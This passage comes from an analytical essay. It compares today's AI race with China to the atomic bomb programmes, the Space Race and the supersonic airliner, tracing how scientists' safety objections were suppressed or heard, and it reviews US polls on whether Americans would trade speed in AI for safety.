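According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves divided the work so that most people knew only what their jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. In the memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he wrote that he wanted nothing published that might draw attention to any part of the project. Workers who did not know that the product was a bomb could not object to its use, and Congress and the press could not debate it.

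The best-organised objections came from Chicago. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. It also made an early case for restraint within the race frame, arguing that if a race was inevitable, America should delay the start "in order to increase our headstart still further" and keep other countries guessing whether the bomb worked.

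Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Officials told him, wrongly, that Stimson was away, and he left the report with a cover note from Compton criticizing it. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read it, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

Still, Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had discussed a demonstration on 31 May. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, members feared that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move American prisoners into the area, or that the plane might be shot down. The committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton and Oppenheimer, then considered their colleagues' views. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration "likely to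 bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems, even though they had just recommended military use.

One of the advisers' suggestions, that the government tell the Soviet Union and other allies about the weapon before using it, may have had some effect. Stimson and President Harry Truman had planned to stall if the Soviets asked, but on 21 June the committee advised Truman to mention a new weapon to them at the coming Potsdam conference.

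Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb effort in 1939, tried to reach Truman directly. His first petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He then softened it to win more support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers accepted that the bomb might be necessary if Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender.

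The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened to Szilard's petition. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped people from circulating it because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. In Chicago, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it up the chain of command to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

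Groves was also looking for a way to punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) reports that on 4 July, while Szilard was still collecting signatures, Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had told him in 1943. If Szilard had leaked a secret, he could have been charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Dannen infers that the lists were used for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. Few signers kept working on weapons, and some had moral reasons to leave.

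The censorship continued after the war. When one of Franck's co-authors asked to publish their report in 1946, project officials deleted several purely political passages that contained no technical information. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, later deciphered most of a heavily inked-out sentence. In it, Franck and his co-authors warned that using the bomb without notice "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent".

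### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about as soon as Franck's group had predicted. Teller and others wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from Groves, asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

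In their report of 30 October 1949, all eight members present at the meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be built. They also worried that even a few explosions would spread radioactivity worldwide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

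The six also answered the argument about Soviet competition. They doubted that an American programme would deter Moscow from starting its own, and thought existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The committee wanted to compete by other means, producing more atomic bombs, including small ones for the battlefield.

The AEC's commissioners opposed a crash programme by three to two, while the military chiefs wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman discussed the question with his three senior advisers for about seven minutes. By most accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. The objectors had been given a formal hearing, but Truman based his decision on the fourth premise of the race argument, that the other side will not show restraint. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public could not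 judge whether he had answered it.

In his memoirs, Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, supported Truman's assumption. He thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited anyway. The Soviets did not test a modern two-stage bomb until November 1955, and York believed that America could have caught up quickly if the Soviets had tested one first. Both men may be right, since a country with a large enough lead can safely wait even when its rival won't.

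### The Oppenheimer hearing

Groves approved Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943 although he was "thoroughly familiar with everything that had been reported" about him, as Groves wrote in a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*. Oppenheimer had Communist friends and relatives, and he lied to security officers that year about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The AEC reviewed his file in 1947 and cleared him again.

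In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. Most of its charges were about his associations, but the last was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had bugged Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and his lawyers could not see classified files that the AEC's lawyer used against him.

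The board unanimously found Oppenheimer "a loyal citizen" but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan cited his disregard for the security system, his susceptibility to influence and a lack of candour. They also found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about his future government work. They accepted that he had not sabotaged the programme, but found that he had shown too little enthusiasm for it after Truman decided to go ahead. Ward Evans, the dissenter, found no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb and called the decision "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

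The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June but changed the reasons. Its majority opinion, signed by three commissioners, relied on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations. It stated that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal, arguing that loyalty included strict obedience to the security rules. Henry Smyth dissented, noting that nothing in the record showed Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

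Officially, the government did not punish Oppenheimer for his advice. His lie in 1943 was a real security offence that an agency could reasonably care about. But the AEC had known about it in 1947, and the main change since then was in his position on weapons. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. She wrote that its leaders had seemed less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear weapons. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

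### How outside scientists won on fallout

Officials at first denied that radiation was much of a problem, and they dismissed reports from Japan of a strange disease as propaganda (Mitchell, 2023, *General Groves and the Radiation 'Hoax'*). Groves told senators that autumn that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die", according to *When Shady Groves Mocked Radiation Effects*.

Scientists inside the programme took the danger more seriously. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air, but he wrote for readers with clearances. After Trinity, Warren had recommended that future tests be held at least 150 miles from any populated area. In 1951 the AEC opened a test site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

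On 1 March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Japanese scientists analysed the ash on the boat, and the AEC had no power to classify their results. Some of the objectors of 1945 also had a public readership by then. Ralph Lapp, who had signed Szilard's petition, explained the extent of the fallout in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which one of Franck's co-authors had helped to found.

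In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. A Senate subcommittee later demanded the names of those who had helped him collect the signatures, and he refused. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers produced results that parents could understand without knowing physics. They collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive substance that falls on pasture, passes into milk and settles in bones and teeth.

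President Dwight Eisenhower appointed his own science advisers in 1957, and some of them disputed claims by Edward Teller and the Atomic Energy Commission that continued nuclear testing was essential. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Fallout was only one reason for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The outside scientists' success was also limited, because the treaty allowed underground testing and the United States exploded more bombs after it than before. Officials accepted the objection to fallout when they could do so without giving up the arms race.

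### The comparison with AI

| Point | The bomb programmes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Germany, then the Soviet Union | China |
| Urgency | To win the war, then to match a Soviet bomb | To keep a lead of some months |
| Charge against critics | Lax security or disloyalty | Disloyalty or helping China |
| Secrecy | Almost total until August 1945 | Company secrets and some classified tests |
| Ownership | The government | Private companies |
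| Public debate | None before Hiroshima, little in 1949 | Hearings, bills, lawsuits and elections |
| Kind of rivalry | A wartime enemy, then a hostile power | A competitor that buys American chips |

Work on the atomic bomb remained urgent after the German threat that prompted it had ended. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and Franck's group knew that the Germans had not come close to a bomb, yet Oppenheimer later testified that Los Alamos had never worked harder than in the months after the surrender. Better evidence about China's aims may likewise not slow American AI companies. But fear of a rival can also be justified, as it was in the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949, when the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon.

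Officials in 1945 could also point to soldiers dying every week as a reason not to delay. The four scientific advisers wrote of an "obligation to our nation" to save American lives. A month spent testing an AI model may lose a company customers and the country part of its lead, but officials can't count deaths caused by the delay.

Private ownership and open debate give today's critics more protection than the atomic scientists had. Szilard's petition, with 70 names on it, ended up in a secret file, whereas the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* published theirs. Oppenheimer had to defend himself before a board chosen by the AEC, while Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won part of its case. But the companies that know most about the dangers of AI also profit from their products, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos did not profit from the bomb.

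The physics of the bomb also made some objections easier to settle. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an If Anyone Builds It essay by campaigners who fear superintelligent AI, points out that Fermi's team understood the dangers of the first nuclear reactor before switching it on. They knew a slightly stronger chain reaction would run out of control, and stopped well short of it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for loss of control of an AI system. An official who considers only risks that can be calculated would have listened to Teller's concern about the atmosphere but would dismiss most people who worry about AI.

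Fallout is the more useful precedent for them because the scientists who raised the alarm could collect their own evidence. A laboratory in St. Louis, for example, could test teeth without the AEC's permission. Outside researchers can test an AI model once a company has released it, but they usually need the company's cooperation to examine one it is still developing or to find out what its agents did in a private test.

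## Safety objections in the Space Race

The atomic scientists of 1945 had to object in secret, but critics of the race to the Moon could publish books and testify to Congress because President John F. Kennedy had announced both the goal and the deadline. Some critics thought the country shouldn't be racing at all, and they were heard but mostly lost. Others accepted the goal and warned that NASA, the civilian space agency, and its contractors were pursuing it carelessly. Their warnings had little effect until a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967.

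### Prestige and a public deadline

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower saw no new military threat in it, but many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind, and Congress created NASA the next year. In April 1961 the Soviets put the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit, and a few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed. President John F. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether any space project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson (1961) replied in *Evaluation of Space Program* that the first such project was a Moon landing, possible by 1966 or 1967.

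On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and "returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. Only one American had been to space by then, for 15 minutes. The word "safely" made the crew's survival part of the goal, so a warning about danger to the astronauts was also a warning that the mission could fail. But safety was much harder to measure than whether NASA was meeting its deadline.

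Kennedy was blunter in private, at a meeting he taped on 21 November 1962 about whether to spend about $400 million more to bring the Moon landing forward by roughly six months. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, he wanted everything NASA did to be "tied into getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". James Webb, NASA's administrator, argued for a broader programme. Kennedy replied that only the lunar race justified such spending, because he was "not that interested in space".

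Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, objected at the meeting that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like and that "we could get a terrible disaster" by landing something on it. He wanted research on the surface to have the highest priority. Kennedy had just said that most space science could wait six or nine months, but he accepted research that the landing depended on. Like the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, Wiesner pointed out a hazard to the mission itself.

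NASA's own leaders argued against going faster. Robert Seamans, the third-ranking official, warned that a crash programme could take longer once it ran into trouble. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, didn't want a public promise to land in 1967, although he thought managers should keep a tight internal schedule for "keeping the pressure on". Kennedy never asked Congress for the extra money. Even a president who called the project a race could accept that speed might be self-defeating, at least when the warning came from the people running the project.

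NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, a commentary on the tape of that meeting, notes that in late 1962 the Soviets had not committed to a Moon landing and did not believe the Americans were serious about one. They did not commit until 1964. By September 1963 Kennedy was worried that the programme would "look like a stunt" without a military use, as a tape released by the John F. Kennedy Library (2011) shows. That month he proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Soviets showed little interest, and Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without congressional consent.

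### Critics of the goal

Eisenhower told Republican congressmen in June 1963 that anyone who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for prestige was "nuts". The same month, the Senate's space committee invited scientists to discuss the country's goals in space. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, testified that the Moon programme was drawing talented people away from other research, including medicine. He had informally polled scientists with no ties to NASA, and 110 of 113 opposed the crewed landing. They were not a random sample, and some eminent scientists, such as the chemist Harold Urey, supported the landing.

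The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued at length against the race to the Moon in *The Moon-Doggle* (1964). He favoured satellites near the Earth, which were useful for communications, weather forecasting and defence, and thought robots could explore deep space more cheaply than people. He believed that the prestige of a landing would soon fade and that the race let Americans avoid problems at home.

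Few of these were strictly safety objections. An essay in Scientific American says many scientists considered human spaceflight "expensive, dangerous and largely symbolic", but in public they argued mostly about the expense. But the critics did question whether to race at all, and supporters answered them with arguments about technology, education and national security. Congress gave NASA $5.1 billion for 1964 instead of the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. The critics belonged to Hallin's sphere of legitimate controversy, perhaps because they included Eisenhower, whose loyalty was hard to question after he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe.

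Safety objections did not change the goal of landing astronauts on the Moon. The Apollo programme supported companies and jobs in many states, and after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, cancelling it would have meant abandoning his best-known promise.

Polls show that public support for Apollo, the US Moon programme, was limited. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found only one poll in which a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost. In that poll, taken at the time of the July 1969 landing, 53 percent thought so. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it.

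Slightly more people supported the Moon landing than supported its cost. More than half of respondents favoured sending people to the Moon in one poll, taken in October 1965. In a 1967 Harris poll reported by HuffPost, 46 percent opposed the landing and 43 percent supported it. The New Atlantis cautions that pollsters asked at irregular intervals and often changed the wording, so small differences between surveys mean little.

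Launius concluded that the government went to the Moon for "hard-edged political reasons" while the public acquiesced. About half the country agreed with the critics, but the critics still lost, probably because few voters cared enough about the subject to vote against a senator over it. The polls covered cost but not danger, so they can't show whether Americans thought NASA was moving too fast. Support has since grown. In a 2026 Ipsos poll taken just after the launch of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, 62 percent said sending people into space was worth the cost (Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*).

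### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire, which burned for about 25 seconds before it used up the oxygen. The inner hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers took almost five minutes to remove it, and by then the men had died from breathing toxic gas, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

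Several people had warned about pure oxygen. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth reviewed the research for NASA and advised against putting anything combustible in the cabin. Frank Hendel of North American Aviation, which was building the capsule, wrote that year that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". Both warnings appear in *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of a NASA history. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric raised the danger of a fire on the ground with Joseph Shea, the spacecraft programme manager, according to *Tragedy and Recovery*, from another NASA history.

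In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, took a team to the contractor, North American, to find out why its work was late and over budget. In the *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company's president that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". The company had postponed one important test article five times, and its cost estimate for a stage of the Moon rocket had more than tripled. Phillips also found poor workmanship, including many defects that NASA's inspectors had caught after the company's missed them. But he was mainly concerned with schedules, costs and management, and treated bad work largely as a cause of delay.

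The capsule reached Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished. NASA eventually recorded nearly 20,000 failures and errors in it, according to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*. Shea told reporters that December that most were trivial, but he hoped to God there was "no safety involved in the things that slip through".

### Thomas Baron's complaints

Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American at the launch site, spent more than a year recording the poor workmanship, contamination, careless testing and broken safety rules he saw there. Baron (1966), in *An Apollo Report*, wrote that nobody should "compromise the safety of the astronauts" merely to keep to a schedule. He also thought the hurry had caused waste that put the project further behind.

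Baron's supervisors mostly ignored him, but NASA listened. In December 1966 he told his fears to his hospital roommate, a technical writer at the space centre, who reported them to NASA's quality control staff. That evening the director of launch operations, Rocco Petrone, sent an inspector to find Baron. The inspector interviewed him twice. NASA then decided that the problems were mainly North American's and asked the company to look into them. Company managers also met Baron, and on 5 January the company dismissed him. He gave NASA a 57-page report later that month, and Petrone received a copy the day before the fire.

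John Hansel, the company's head of quality control, later said that North American had good grounds to fire Baron because he had broken its procedures. Baron had also leaked his findings to reporters. But on the day of the fire, Hansel had told a local reporter that Baron was one of the most conscientious inspectors he had ever had, though "too much of a perfectionist". According to the reporter, Hansel agreed that most of the alleged faults were real. One NASA engineer joked that if the centre had acted on all of Baron's complaints, nobody would have reached the Moon until 2069. The joke shows how easily a long list of faults could look like obstruction under a deadline.

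NASA's historians are right that Baron's evidence was weak. He relied heavily on hearsay, and when he told a congressional committee that a colleague knew exactly what had caused the fire, the colleague denied it. He had not identified the combination of pure oxygen and flammable material that killed the crew. He got a hearing, but lost his job before anyone had fully answered him. His case is poor evidence that NASA ignored a specific prediction of the fire, but better evidence that people who reported defects could put their jobs at risk.

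### Whether the deadline muted warnings

Senator J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, blamed the Apollo 1 fire on "the inflexible, but meaningless, goal" of putting an American on the Moon by 1970. The *New York Times* took a similar view. NASA's review board gave a different explanation. Six of its eight members worked for the agency, as Time's *Space* noted, which troubled some members of Congress. The director of the launch centre told employees to discuss the technical side of the accident only with the board until it had reported. Even so, the board's roughly 3,000 pages of findings were severe.

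The board concluded that NASA and the contractor had concentrated on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". They had not classed the test as hazardous because NASA kept that label for tests that involved fuel, explosives, high-pressure tanks or altitude chambers, and a rehearsal on an unfueled rocket involved none of them. As a result, nobody had posted firemen or doctors at the capsule. In effect, anyone who thought a routine test was dangerous had to prove it. After six years of flights in pure oxygen without a fatal fire, warnings like Paige's were easy to dismiss. The Senate committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency".

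Some decisions that look reckless in hindsight were attempts to keep the crew safe. Engineers rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space. They considered a mixture of gases but thought pure oxygen safer, simpler and lighter. With a mixture, astronauts could get the bends if the cabin lost pressure. The engineers misjudged which dangers were greater, but they could have done so without a deadline.

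The deadline affected how much NASA tested. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that the landing might slip to 1971, and he cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Moon rocket from six to three. NASA flew only two before putting people on board, a risk that turned out well. The clearest evidence about the capsule comes from Webb, who told senators in November 1967 that the redesign used some knowledge NASA had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His main example of the changes was removing combustible material from the cabin.

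According to Webb, the deadline helped determine which known problems NASA would fix before the first flight and which could wait for a later version of the capsule, though it did not stop people from speaking up. Complacency made it easier to postpone repairs, because delay seemed reasonable when nobody expected a fire.

### Mondale's questions and the repairs

Congress learned of the Phillips review through a leak in February 1967, when a reporter told Walter Mondale, a new Democratic senator from Minnesota, that it existed. Mondale, who had not seen the report, asked Webb about it at a hearing. NASA at first denied its existence, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Webb later told Mondale privately that he should have raised the matter in private. "I'm a United States senator, this is public business," Mondale recalled answering, in an interview printed in The Space Review's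 *When Senator Walter Mondale went to the Moon*.

The Senate committee accepted NASA's testimony that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire. Two Republican members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were less sure. They noted that nobody had found the exact source of ignition, and that the capsule that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's inspection. They wrote that a delay into the 1970s for the sake of safety "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". The full committee defended the target date as a management tool but agreed that safety came first.

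Mondale supported Apollo but asked whether NASA was running the programme safely. He later questioned the cost of the space shuttle, and people came to remember him as an enemy of the Moon landing. A 1998 television drama cast him as a villain, and a *Washington Post* critic reviewing it called him a "Luddite from Hell". Thirty years after he raised his safety questions, some admirers of the programme mistook them for opposition to its goal.

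After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the capsule and changed who had to prove it was safe. It replaced the capsule's two hatches with a single one that opened outward in about five seconds. Engineers ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials to find ones that resisted fire. NASA also stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen instead. It created a flight safety office that did not answer to the programme's managers, and promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were completely satisfied.

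The national goal helped protect funding for repairs after the Apollo 1 fire. Its deadline had made repairs hard to justify before the fire, but now gave Congress a reason to fund them. NASA's cost estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because the schedule was longer. Congress cut the agency's 1968 budget request by $511 million, but took only $50 million of that from Apollo. North American agreed not to charge for changes that resulted directly from the fire.

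Crewed flights resumed on 11 October 1968, after a pause of more than 20 months, and NASA still reached the Moon five months before its deadline. One reason is that the lunar module, the landing craft, was not ready until the summer of 1969. The pause also gave the makers of other late equipment time to catch up. A safety delay sets a project back little when the project is already waiting for something else, so Δq, the added chance of losing the lead in the earlier decision rule, was much smaller than the length of the pause suggests.

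### The supersonic airliner

Kennedy started another prestige project on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American announced that it would buy Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. He wanted the government to help pay for a better American one. But an aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency tested public tolerance of sonic booms by having military jets make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in about six months. The city depended heavily on aviation and had welcomed the test. Most residents told interviewers that they could learn to live with the booms, but about a quarter said they could not, and thousands complained. Supporters of the supersonic airliner could cite the majority, but if the same share of people objected along every route across the country, the plane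 would have tens of millions of opponents.

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups later joined the campaign against the supersonic transport. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a White House review of the project, testified against it while the administration kept his panel's report secret. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, warned that the aircraft's exhaust could damage the ozone layer and cause skin cancer. Some congressmen ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs, which was irrelevant to his warning.

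On 24 March 1971 the Senate refused further funding for the American supersonic airliner by 51 votes to 46. The race argument was stronger in one respect than it had been for the Moon in 1962, because both rival aircraft had already made their first flights, the Soviet airliner in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. Supporters of the American aircraft also warned that thousands of workers would lose their jobs.

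The objections to the supersonic airliner succeeded partly because voters could hear the noise that harmed them, and the government had produced some of the best evidence. The objections also weakened the business case. Officials could answer the noise complaints by keeping supersonic flights away from land, but an airliner that could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles would have fewer buyers. Senators who did not care about noise could then vote against it as a waste of money. Opponents needed to win only one funding vote, and no president had publicly staked the nation's honour on finishing the aircraft by a set date. It is unclear whether the noise objections would have succeeded if the aircraft had promised large profits.

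Most AI companies raise their money privately, so critics can't stop a project by persuading the Senate to withhold funds. Critics usually have to get a new law passed, which is harder.

### The "Sputnik moment" analogy

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's achievement that shocks a country into a national effort. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, and six months later the AI Action Plan promised to win the AI race as the country had won the space race. Politico had already asked in 2019 whether another Sputnik moment was coming in AI, and The Intercept replied that people who used such language never explained what beating China would mean. It added that the rockets of the 1950s were part of a nuclear arms race, which cheerful accounts of the space race leave out.

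The analogy between the Space Race and AI holds in some ways. DeepSeek's model surprised many Americans and embarrassed an industry that had assumed it had a comfortable lead. Kennedy declared a race to the Moon before the Soviets had committed to a landing, and American officials now speak of a race to superintelligence although the evidence that China is pursuing it is weak. The Soviets later joined the race to the Moon, so a race can become real after one side declares it.

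The Space Race analogy fails because AI has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argued. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, adds that nobody agrees on what artificial general intelligence is, so reaching it may not mark a clear end either. This matters for safety because an official in the 1960s who postponed a repair until after the moon landing was at least naming a date, while officials who promise to write AI rules once the race is won could postpone them indefinitely.

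The two races also differ in who bears the risk. Grissom and his crew were military pilots who knew that spaceflight was dangerous, though they did not know that this test was. People whose hospital or bank an AI system disrupts did not volunteer for the risk, so they are more like the residents of Oklahoma City. NASA could also ground every American crew on its own authority, whereas no one had the authority to stop the whole AI industry after the break-ins of 2026.

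People who cite the Space Race as a reason to move quickly on AI tend to leave out its diplomacy. On the day of the Apollo 1 fire, two and a half years before the Moon landing, American, Soviet and British representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit. Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft's parachute failed. NASA administrator James Webb asked whether "full cooperation" between the two countries could have saved the lives each had lost.

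## Whether the framing persuades the public

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI. Far fewer would give up safety rules to stay ahead, although the number depends on how pollsters describe the rules' drawbacks. Politicians often cite the wish to lead as evidence that the public opposes regulation.

### How much Americans want to lead

In the spring of 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the country to lead in AI, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND called the results "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the administration's view of AI as a must-win contest.

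In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question, with answer choices in words instead of numbers. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all.

The difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent a year later doesn't show that support fell, because measuring a change requires repeating the same question, and the two polls used different scales. RAND labelled only the ends of its scale, so someone who chose 7 might have picked either "very" or "somewhat" important from Pew's list. If "somewhat" counts, Pew's total is 77 percent, which is higher than RAND's. RAND's top label also mentioned the national interest, which may have led people to think more about the country than about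 their own jobs or families.

In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people over 65 saying so compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Trump's speeches may have produced some of the party gap, but Republicans could have held these views before he gave them.

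A RAND finding suggests that speakers who invoke China often appeal to an attitude people already have. Respondents who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND inferred that the worry comes from people's general view of China. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although the strongest public models are American.

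Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up to lead, so none of this supports the phrase "must-win". In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults to rate the importance of several goals for government policy on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about human control but differed sharply over competition with other countries.

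### When people have to choose

Pollsters have also asked people to choose between caution and speed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, ran one such poll in June 2024, and TIME reported on it. Gallup asked about the choice in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the national commission on AI closed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes the results. Fox News asked voters its own version of the question that December, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on that poll.

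Four more polls followed in 2026. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Politico published polls in May (Politico, 2026, *Poll*) and September (summarised in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Quinnipiac University released one at the end of September (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

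| Poll | What caution might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86 percent for independent safety standards, 9 percent against |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80 percent for keeping safety rules, 9 percent for speed |
| Balara, December 2025 | Less rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent for care, 20 percent for speed |
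| TIME, June 2024 | Not being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75 percent of each party for care |
| Swartz, April 2026 | The lead, which might go to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026, Trump voters | Faster development in China | 54 percent of non-MAGA voters for safety; MAGA voters split 42 to 42 |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Falling behind after a slowdown | Split |

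Support for caution tends to be lower where the question names a more definite loss to a rival. But the polls differ in other ways, including who answered and what kind of caution they were offered, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from mentioning China. People may also accept a rule more readily than a slowdown, because a safety standard sounds like something a good company could meet without stopping work.

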